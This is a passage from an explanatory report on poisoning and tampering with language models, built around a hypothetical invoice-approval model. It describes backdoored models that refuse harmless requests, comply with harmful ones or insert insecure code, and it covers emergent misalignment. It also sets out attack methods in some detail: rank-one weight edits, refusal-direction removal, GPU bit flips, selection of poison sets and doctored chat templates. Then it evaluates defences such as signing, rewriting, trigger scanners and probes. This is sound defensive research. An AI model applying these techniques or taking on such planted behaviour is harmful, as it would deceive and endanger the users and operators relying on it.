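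Those were multiple-choice questions, and few people talk to a chatbot that way. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model gave its original answers in most configurations. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false claim only 16 per cent of the time. In open-ended coding tasks, however, the retrained model wrote a planted security flaw into 60 per cent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training.

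They also call the effect under DPO comparable, which seems overstated, since the false choice appeared in 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open ones. No one has shown the attack working against a commercial chatbot, whose provider may filter ratings in ways outsiders can't see. Honest ratings can also cause problems, as OpenAI's sycophantic model update of 2025 showed.

### Which examples the attacker picks

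Most experiments choose the poisoned examples at random from a larger pool. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, measured how much that choice affects the attack's success. They changed only which examples they poisoned, and kept the same model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples. Across three backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights, the attack success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent.

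They then trained a small model to predict which sets would work and tested only the ones it rated highest. The table shows the result with 900 to 1,000 clean examples.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Random sets, average (per cent) | Selected set (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 9 | 20 | 80 |
| Output a destructive command | 9 | 29 | 69 |
| Agree to harmful requests | 5 | 34 | 58 |

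The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of selection, because it sets the best of about ten tested sets against an average. In a smaller version of the experiment, which allows a fairer comparison, random sets averaged 24 per cent across the three backdoors, the best of 1,500 random sets reached 56 per cent, and selection with the same number of test runs reached 77 per cent. So more than half of the gain came from trying many sets and keeping the best. With either method, an attacker who can afford the trials does far better than the random average. Muhamed and colleagues put the cost at roughly 75 to 150 dollars of computing.

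When the researchers doubled the clean data but kept the same selected sets, the attack success rate fell to zero under the training method they had used for selection. Under the more usual method, which updates the weights after each small batch, it still reached 71 per cent in some runs. They did not test false ratings, poisoned pretraining data, or active defences against the selected sets.

These results mean that carefully chosen poison could succeed with fewer examples than other experiments used, such as the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed in one fine-tuning attack. A defence that stops randomly chosen poison may also fail against carefully chosen poison.

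### Effects beyond the examples

Changing a model's advice to everyone takes many more examples than planting a backdoor. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmful answers to questions about real patients' notes. The model then recommended a vaccine in 20.4 per cent of cases and dangerous drug combinations in 60.2 per cent. After fine-tuning on clean answers, the figures were 99.5 and 0.5 per cent. The harmful results came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone. In mixed datasets, the harm grew with the share of poisoned examples, and in some tests it levelled off only when that share reached around 75 per cent.

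Anyone reviewing a dataset in that state would almost certainly notice the poisoning, but someone who looked only at the models' benchmark scores might not. On three standard sets of medical questions, most poisoned models scored within four percentage points of their clean counterparts, and the largest drop was 6.5 points.

In that study, the harm stayed close to the subject of the data. Betley and colleagues found that it can spread much further, an effect they named emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned several models on code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

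In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational did not produce it either. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering. Writing flawed code for a student who asked for it is helpful, while giving it to a user without telling them is not. A security expert could find the flaws in either insecure dataset, but would have no obvious reason to predict that one of them would change how the model answers questions about other subjects.

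Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is even harder to detect by reading the training data. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the sequences, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them, and the student took on the teacher's trait. This worked when both models came from the same base model and generally failed when they did not. That pattern suggests that learning to imitate the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves a student with nearly the same weights toward the teacher. It seems less likely that the numbers carry a hidden message that any model could read. The need for a shared base model limits the risk, but developers often train a model on the outputs of a closely related one.

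### What a reviewer of the dataset could see

Some poisoned examples are obvious to anyone who reads them. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples paired harmless requests with a refusal or a destructive command, and the researchers did not try to hide them. A person could read all 909 examples in two or three days.

False ratings are harder to spot. Checking the 42,500 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's experiment at a minute each would take one person about 18 working weeks. A harmful prompt isn't evidence of tampering, because the dataset exists to teach the model how to handle such prompts. An odd choice isn't either, since honest raters often disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes such noise to difficult judgements, a shortage of experts and consistent differences between raters. Even the reward model trained on clean data disagreed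 with the human choice on 27 per cent of test pairs. At that rate, a reviewer who checked every rating the model disagreed with would have to read about 11,000 honest ratings along with the 2,100 false ones.

A search for repeated phrases would probably find a fixed trigger, even an innocent-looking one, but it would not help when the trigger is an ordinary topic. In another of Muhamed and colleagues' tests, for example, two poisoned shopping sessions taught an agent to buy a particular expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers.

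In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) did not try to detect poisoned examples. They had a language model rewrite every training example, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks and four models, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6 to 30.7 per cent, a large improvement that still left nearly a third of attempts working. Rewriting also would not correct a swapped rating, because the wording can be accurate even when the choice is false.

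The haulage company has an advantage over most of these reviewers because it can check each label against an order. If its accounts staff checked 400 of the 40,000 invoices at random, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the contractor's 200 false ones, and on average they would find two. Each would look like an ordinary clerical mistake unless somebody compared the false invoices and noticed the same odd mark on them.

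## Altered weights and model files

An attacker who changes a finished model leaves its training data untouched, so even a complete review of the haulage company's 40,000 invoices would find nothing wrong. The attacker can edit particular weights in a stored file, disturb the memory of the machine that runs the model, or publish a doctored copy for others to download. The attacker can also change only the files and settings that come with the weights.

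### A doctored copy under a plausible name

Many companies get their models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can publish models and datasets. An attacker can take a popular open-weight model, fine-tune it to misbehave, and upload the result under a name that suggests an official release or a useful variant. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly. The new file can have the same size and format as the original, and users expect a variant to have different weights.

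In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that the fine-tuning is cheap. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first trained a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine running it. The work took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars.

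Ten examples is close to the nine that Muhamed and colleagues used in some of their attacks, but the number matters less here because someone who publishes a doctored model controls the whole fine-tuning dataset and can use ten thousand examples if ten are too few. The haulage company's contractor, by contrast, has to get each false invoice past the accounts staff. Digital Trends also reports that larger models were easier to compromise. A news report is weak evidence for such a trend, and the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues gave opposite results on the effect of model size.

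Other demonstrations support the main finding. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, trained five open-weight models of different designs to insert malicious code into particular software projects, and found this simple and reliable for all five. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can let attackers run code remotely through coding agents. Both papers come from companies that sell security products, which is a reason to treat their wording with caution, but academic experiments on fine-tuning make the results easy to believe.

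An ordinary request can trigger harmful behavior in a tampered model. In *Poison with Style*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, researchers fine-tuned models to write vulnerable code when a prompt shows a particular coding style. The attacker doesn't need access to the prompt, because developers who normally code in that style supply the trigger themselves.

Fine-tuning a model on a limited dataset can make it seem better while giving it a significant bias. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) showed this in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, which studied models for jobs such as analysing security alerts.

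The haulage company would go on to fine-tune a downloaded model on its own records. That might weaken a backdoor, as clean training sometimes did for Souly and colleagues, but it can also bring out planted behaviour. Researchers have built models that behave normally until the downloader fine-tunes them on harmless data. The models then produced unrequested advertising, refused requests needlessly or complied with harmful ones, across a range of datasets and training settings. Tests run only on arrival would miss this behaviour, so the company has to repeat them after its own fine-tuning.

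Some companies run downloaded models on their own servers because they don't want their data to pass through a foreign provider. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, points out that these companies are treating the network or the provider as the threat. An agent on a company's own server still has whatever tools the company gave it, and a doctored model can misuse them, such as the invoice model's ability to release a payment.

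Inspecting the weights is little help at present. An engineer can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that nobody can do anything close to this with a model. The post compares the problem to one in Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, which described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable form) that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the backdoor. Models can inherit behaviour in a similar way when one developer fine-tunes another's model and a third fine-tunes the result.

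Semgrep also remarks that users may disagree about whether a change to a model is poisoning or an alignment problem. Developers use the same methods as poisoning to teach a model to refuse certain requests. The difference is whether the publisher was entitled to make the change and told users about it.

Users download altered models in large numbers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone removed their tendency to refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Each differs from its original, so comparing the two would not show whether the uploader had also added a backdoor.

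The researchers also tested whether a user could switch off such a backdoor without finding it first. They tried activation steering, which pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction while it runs, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Anthropic had published six general questions for detecting hidden behaviour, but a direction built from them worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

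As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The same month brought the more worrying possibility that an intruder at the hosting site, Hugging Face, had altered models without changing their names. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and said the company had verified that its published software packages were clean. This is limited reassurance because, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* observes of the company's later findings, the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked write access.

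### Editing one stored fact

Someone with write access to a model's file can also change a single fact the model has learned without building a training set. The technique depends on how language models seem to store facts.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. This part receives a key k, a list of numbers that represents something in the text, such as the drug insulin. It multiplies k by a matrix W, a grid of weights, to get a second list of numbers, the value Wk, which helps the model retrieve the fact that insulin treats high blood sugar.

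Suppose the attacker wants the key for insulin, k\*, to produce a different value, v\*, that leads the model to say insulin treats low blood sugar. The attacker replaces W with

W′ = W + c r

where c is a column of numbers and r is a row. Their product is a grid of the same size as W. Mathematicians call it a rank-one matrix because every column in it is a multiple of c.

The attacker sets c to the difference between the new value and the old one, v\* − Wk\*, and chooses r so that r times k\* equals 1. The edited layer then gives

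W′k\* = Wk\* + c(rk\*) = v\*

For any other key k, the value shifts by c multiplied by the number rk. If rk is close to zero, the shift is too small to matter.

A small example shows the trade-off. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and let k\* be (1, 0), so the old value is (2, 0). To get the new value (0, 5), the attacker needs c = (−2, 5). With r = (1, 0), the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (5, 3) and maps k\* to (0, 5). A second key, (0, 1), still gives (0, 3). But a similar key, (0.1, 1), overlaps slightly with k\*, so it now gives (0, 3.5) instead of (0.2, 3).

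Choosing r = (1, −0.1) instead would protect that similar key completely, but it would move the value for (0, 1) from (0, 3) to (0.2, 2.5). In practice, the attacker computes r from a large sample of ordinary text, so that the values for the keys the model uses most often change least. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so the attacker has much more room to avoid side effects, but never enough to protect every possible key.

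Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used rank-one edits to plant false medical facts. They tested 1,025 such facts and changed about 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, roughly the size of a single matrix. GPT-J, one of the models, has about 6 billion weights, and the edited matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or 67 million weights. An edit changes all 67 million, but the column c and row r that define it contain only 20,480 numbers in total.

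On average, the edits made the false completion of a sentence much more probable and the correct one less probable, and the effect persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt. The edits also affected what the model wrote about related topics. For example, after an edit linking aspirin to cancer treatment, it mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. The rank-one method planted the false statements more successfully than fine-tuning on them did, and it changed unrelated answers less.

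To test this on realistic questions, the researchers wrote 1,048 false statements tied to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited version of Meta's Llama-3 8B gave a different answer from the original on 36 per cent of the questions. Some of the changed answers may have been correct, since the original model made mistakes too. Han and colleagues also used the method to weaken the safety training of a Llama-3 chat model. Editing one layer raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 2 to 58 per cent on a standard test.

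The edits left perplexity unchanged, which the researchers took as evidence that general performance had not suffered. It probably had not suffered much, but perplexity is also a poor way to detect a change this narrow. If an edit cuts the probability of ten tokens in a 100,000-token test text from 0.5 to 0.001 each, the average loss rises by only about 0.0006, and perplexity by 0.06 per cent. But a doctor who asks about the drug gets a fluent, confident falsehood. A check against a medical database, like the one Alber and colleagues built, could still catch it.

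These results are from 2024, and weight edits that succeeded on earlier models have had less effect on newer open ones. Attack success varies widely between models, and larger models are not consistently easier or harder to edit.

A rank-one change can also suppress a model's refusals. Suppose the model represents refusal along one direction d, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. Subtracting the column d times the row dᵀW from a weight matrix W, where dᵀ is d written as a row, leaves the matrix's output with no component along d. Repeating this across a model's matrices is one common way to make the abliterated models on Hugging Face. Users can see from the names that these models have been changed, whereas a malicious edit would come without a label. If the publisher's original is available, users can detect an edit to the stored file by checking it against the original's checksum or signature,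 but this won't show which fact has changed.

### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker can change the copy of the weights in a server's memory without changing the stored file, and may not need write permission for either.

Computers often store each weight as 16 bits. In the common format called half precision, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e, and ten hold a fraction f, a whole number between 0 and 1,023. For ordinary values, the number is

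±2^(e−15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, e becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes the weight much less.

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
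| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |

A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up thousands of these products. If a weight of 32,768 meets an input of 0.1, the product is about 3,277, in a sum that might otherwise be 1 or 2. The huge sum passes to later layers and can turn the output into nonsense. Nearly all weights in a typical model are smaller than 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit of such a weight multiplies it by 65,536. A random fault hits that bit only one time in 16, so most accidental flips do little.

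The effect of a flipped bit also depends on the number format. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. If the operator stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers with a shared scale, a single flip in a weight can move it by at most half the available range. A flip in the shared scale would do more harm.

Attackers can flip bits on purpose with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits in rows of cells, and a program that rapidly accesses certain rows can disturb the cells in neighbouring rows. The program doesn't need permission to write to those rows, but it must run on hardware that uses the same memory. This could happen when a cloud provider lets several customers share one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models.

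Researchers had known of Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to GPUs made by NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips. The experiments used the A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. GPU memory is harder to attack, partly because it refreshes its cells every 32 milliseconds or less and may contain undisclosed defences. The researchers nevertheless caused bit flips and used them to lower the accuracy of AI models. They expected their analysis to apply to other GPUs, but they demonstrated the attack only on the A6000.

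NVIDIA's main recommended defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits that the hardware can use to detect and correct a flipped bit in the data. A common design corrects one flipped bit in each small block of memory and detects two, but three or more in the same block can go undetected. Early attacks on GPUs flipped so few bits that several rarely fell in the same block.

ECC now looks like a weaker defence than it did in 2025. *GPUThor* (2026) reports GPU attacks that cause up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier ones, and concludes that ECC is not a secure defence. If flips were rare and random, the chance of two in the same block would rise with the square of their number, so 23,500 times as many flips would make such a pair about 550 million times as likely. Real flips aren't random, so this figure only indicates the scale. ECC is still worth switching on,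 because it repairs accidental faults and makes an attack harder.

If an attacker turned the invoice model's output into nonsense, the accounts staff would notice immediately. Making the model approve one supplier's invoices would be much harder, because the attacker would have to flip particular bits in particular weights. But *GPUThor* also describes recent attacks that used GPU bit flips to gain control of the whole system. An intruder with that much control could change weights directly, including with a rank-one edit.

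A flip in memory doesn't change the stored file, so the file still matches its checksum. Restarting the server loads a clean copy and restores the model but destroys the evidence, so operators who suspect a flip should first copy the weights out of memory and compare them with the file. They can also make this comparison at regular intervals, or have the model answer a few fixed questions whose exact outputs they know. Neither method identifies the cause, because a flip from an ageing chip looks the same as one from an attacker. Renting a whole GPU rather than a share of one keeps other customers' programs away from the memory.

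### The same weights with different surroundings

A model's behaviour also depends on the number format of its weights, the software that loads it, and the text the server adds to each request. Someone who can edit any of these can change the outputs while the weights still match the publisher's checksum.

Operators often convert weights to a format with fewer bits, called quantisation, so that the model needs less memory. Conversion rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If the available values are 0.1 apart, then 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. Rounding usually only reduces accuracy slightly. But whoever publishes the weights can exploit it, because two versions of a model that behave differently at full precision can become identical after rounding. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once the user converts them. Nobody tampers with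 the file after publication, so a signature would be valid. The haulage company's best defence is to test the converted version it will use and compare the answers with those of the original.

A change in the serving software can accidentally have a similar effect. Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in 2025 to faults of this kind.

Chat models also need a template, a small piece of code that turns a conversation into the single block of text the model takes as input and marks where the user's words begin and end. Templates often come in the same package as the weights, and few users read them. A doctored template can add an instruction to every request, or only to requests that contain a certain word, which works much like a backdoor but requires no training. The user sees the original question and a strange answer, but not the added instruction.

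Anyone who can edit an operator's settings can abuse the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives a model, in the same way. In 2025, an unauthorised edit to the system prompt changed the answers of xAI's chatbot Grok. Changes to the template or system prompt are much easier to find than altered weights because they are readable text. An operator can compare the template with the publisher's version, require a second person to approve edits to the system prompt, and log the complete text that reaches the model, since a log of only what the user typed would miss the added instruction.

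Some model files can also run code when opened, the danger that the Australian Cyber Security Centre described. Python, which developers use to write most AI software, has a storage format called pickle that can hold instructions as well as data. A program that opens a pickle file may carry out those instructions before the model produces any output. Malicious instructions could copy passwords or change the weights of every other model on the server.

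The defences here are more developed than those against a doctored model. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, used to load arbitrary objects from a file by default. Since version 2.6, it has by default accepted only numerical data and other types classed as safe, as Hive Security explains. Companies can also use formats such as safetensors, which hold numbers and descriptive labels but no code.

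Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for malicious content, but the scanner can miss it. Hive Security describes two malicious models that got past the scanner because their makers had compressed them in an unexpected way. The scanner also doesn't check whether the weights have been tampered with. The haulage company could confirm that a file contains no hidden program, load it safely, and still have a model that approves marked invoices.

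## Checking data and models before release

Before the haulage company puts its invoice model into use, it can check the files, the training data and the trained model. File checks are the most certain, but they show only whether a file has changed and who vouched for it. Checks for poisoning itself are much less certain.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery, often a code of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the company hashes its weights on Monday and gets the same code on Friday, the file has not changed since Monday, but it could have been tampered with before then.

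A hash doesn't show who computed it, so an intruder who replaces a model on a download site can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this. The publisher creates it from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The user still has to check whose key it is, because an impostor with a plausible account name can put a valid signature on a doctored model. Someone who has stolen the real publisher's key can do the same.

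Suppose the contractor's 200 false invoices are already among the 40,000 when the accounts manager signs the dataset on 1 March. The technical staff verify that signature on 3 March, train the model, and sign the weights on 5 March. The server verifies the signature on the weights and loads the model on 8 March. Every check correctly passes, because the dataset is the one the manager signed and the weights are the ones that training produced. The model still approves marked invoices, because it learned to do so from the false invoices in the signed dataset.

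If the contractor had added the invoices on 2 March, the check on 3 March would have failed. A signature therefore protects the data only against changes made after signing. The company would do better to sign each batch of labels as it arrives, after somebody has compared a sample with the orders.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA guidance covers three risks. One is the data supply chain, meaning data that other people collected and may have got wrong or poisoned. Another is maliciously modified data, and the last is data drift. The guidance lists ten general measures against them, of which three concern integrity directly:

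- hash the data, and check the hashes after storage and transport
- sign the original dataset, and have whoever makes a later revision sign that revision
- record where the data came from and every change to it in a signed, append-only ledger.

Staff can add entries to an append-only ledger but cannot alter old ones. Typically each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break every later link. In the haulage company's ledger, the 200 invoices would appear as the contractor's signed additions. The ledger would not show that the invoices are false, but once somebody identified one as false, the company could pull out everything else the contractor had supplied.

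The other measures are mostly ordinary data security: encryption, access controls, secure storage and deletion, protected computing environments, privacy techniques and regular risk assessments. They would keep out an intruder, but they would not have stopped the contractor, who had permission to add invoices.

Records of which models a model was derived from are weaker than the guidance's ledger. In a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that two common formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record this information but provide no cryptographic proof of it. A publisher can therefore falsely claim that a model was derived from a reputable one. The draft, so far one person's proposal, proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each output.

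### How far developers have adopted model signing

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing library that handles models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced the specification in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). A large model usually consists of many files, and the publisher signs a list of their hashes so that a change to any file can be detected.

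Publishers can sign models with Sigstore, a service that spares them from having to guard a key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that expires within minutes, and the service records the signature in a public log. The commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require users to state whose signature they expect when they verify a model, which guards against impostors with plausible names.

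According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The status of signing on Google's site Kaggle is unclear, because an OpenSSF case study describes it as already integrated there but also calls the work with Kaggle an experiment. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) divides adoption into maturity levels, which suggests that many organisations are still at an early one. Most of these accounts come from companies and groups that promote the specification, and they are poor evidence of how many downloaded models carry a signature or how many users check it.

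### Filtering and rewriting the data

A filter is meant to remove poisoned examples before training. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes one approach, which is to search for words that occur almost only with one label. This works only where examples have labels, as the haulage company's do. If 70 per cent of ordinary invoices are labelled "pay", the chance that 200 randomly chosen ones all have that label is 0.7^200, or about one in 10^31, so a filter that counted the odd mark as a feature would flag it. But a program that first converted each invoice to plain text would discard the mark along with the layout.

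Filters that look for odd words have a similar weakness. Kim and Lee tested one that deletes out-of-place words from each input when someone uses the model. In a model with 7 billion weights, the filter cut the attack success rate from 83.5 to 29.4 per cent when the trigger was a rare token, but only from 96.3 to 86.6 per cent when the trigger was a type of sentence structure.

Rewriting does not require the developer to recognise the poison. In Halloran and Bhatt's tests, the average attack success rate was 30.7 per cent when harmless examples guided the rewriting and 40.2 per cent when they did not.

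The defence also helped against poison that has no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models on a dataset in which 2 per cent of the examples were malicious. The models then complied with an average of 69 per cent of harmful requests, up from 13 per cent. Rewriting reduced this to 31 per cent, which still left the models much less safe than before fine-tuning.

Rewriting the data caused almost no measured loss in quality. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four models on an ordinary instruction dataset and on a rewritten copy, then compared average scores on seven general benchmarks. Three models scored slightly higher with the rewritten data, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and the fourth scored the same. Scores on individual benchmarks fell by up to 1.2 points. However, these benchmarks tested general knowledge and instruction following, so they would not detect whether a rewriter had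 changed an amount or a date in invoice data.

In a timing test on one model, the whole process took 6.48 minutes instead of 4.68, an increase of 38.5 per cent. This extra time is added once per training run. A rival defence that screens the model's output as it is produced did worse on average, at 49.0 per cent. It also made generating answers nearly a hundred times slower, and that delay recurs with every use.

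The rewriting model was itself an abliterated model from Hugging Face, presumably because a model that refuses harmful text can't rewrite it. A company that copied this set-up would be using another altered model it had downloaded to clean its data, a drawback that gets little attention in the paper.

### Reconstructing a trigger

After training, a tester can try to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a scanner for this. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

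The scanner first gives the model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens. Poisoned training examples often come out, trigger included. The scanner then collects strings that recur across these outputs and places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts. It calculates

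L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the output, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it collapses when a trigger forces a fixed response. D is based on the log-probability of what the model would have written without the candidate, and it drops when the candidate changes the answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and checks whether any of them changes the model's responses across many prompts.

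The tester doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token of a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, though partial triggers were less likely to work on other models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence, and it caught 36. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. However, the final check on those models used a program that looks for security flaws, so the tester had to suspect insecure code beforehand. This weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour.

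Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model that a company offers only as an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. The invoice model would probably be a hard case, because it normally answers with a single confident word, so its output has little entropy for a trigger to reduce.

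Other researchers have had less success with the approach. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, it detected two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in one series of novels, rather than a specific string. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted related to the novels. The researchers used a single setting and short outputs, so they tested the scanner's premise rather than the full scanner, but the result suggests that models reproduce memorised poisoned data much less readily when the trigger has no fixed wording.

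Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning, already knowing what the backdoor did. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading activations with a probe

A model's activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build the most basic kind, a tester records activations for two groups of texts and subtracts the second group's average from the first's to get a direction w. The tester then scores any new activation h by the dot product w·h. A high score means the model's internal state resembles the first group's.

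*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which such probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes worked even when the tester built them from general pairs of texts unrelated to the trigger.

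A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of marked invoices and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. At 600 invoices a day, it would raise six false alarms daily. If the attacker sent one marked invoice every 20 working days, staff would check about 120 harmless invoices for each marked one, which is manageable and far fewer than the 12,000 received in that time.

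Probes are weak as a check before release, though, because they respond only when the backdoor is active, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no input that activates it. They make more sense on a running system, where the attacker supplies the trigger. Probes may also be fragile. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which detection depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who knows the probe could also train a model to evade it.

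*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a more detailed way of reading activations, which splits them into many separate features. The researchers used a harmless backdoor that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the language switch, though other features did control it. A developer who finds the internal sign of a backdoor may therefore still not know what to remove.

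### Comparing a model with its base

A company that fine-tunes a model usually still has the original, or can download it again. Any behaviour that fine-tuning planted must be a difference between the two models, but fine-tuning also makes intended changes, so a difference alone does not prove tampering.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) presents a method for separating the two kinds of change. It looks for poisoning that affects a whole task without a trigger, such as a model working a certain name into every short verse it writes. The method needs only the outputs and token probabilities of both models.

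It starts with a list of 141 tasks, each with up to 30 prompts. For each prompt, both models read the same text, and the method compares their probabilities for the next token at every position. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m).

The divergence between the base model's and the fine-tuned model's token probabilities is zero when the two models agree. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.10, out of a maximum of 0.69. The method averages the divergence over each task and shortlists the three tasks with the highest averages.

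The method then samples answers from both models on those tasks and looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If one occurs in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, the method reports that model as poisoned and names the task.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned versions each of a Llama model and a Qwen model, both of moderate size. The table shows how often the method reported the right task.

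| Models tested | Correct reports |
|---|---|
| All poisoned Llama models | 56 of 108 |
| Llama models with an attack success rate of 60 per cent or more | 45 of 53 |
| All poisoned Qwen models | 61 of 108 |
| Llama models, with the test prompts reworded | 34 of 108 |

The method missed roughly half of the tampered Llama models, but most of those rarely produced the planted content. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, a Qwen model that had learned the phrase "make sure" from its harmless training data. Of another 48 clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on the random seed.

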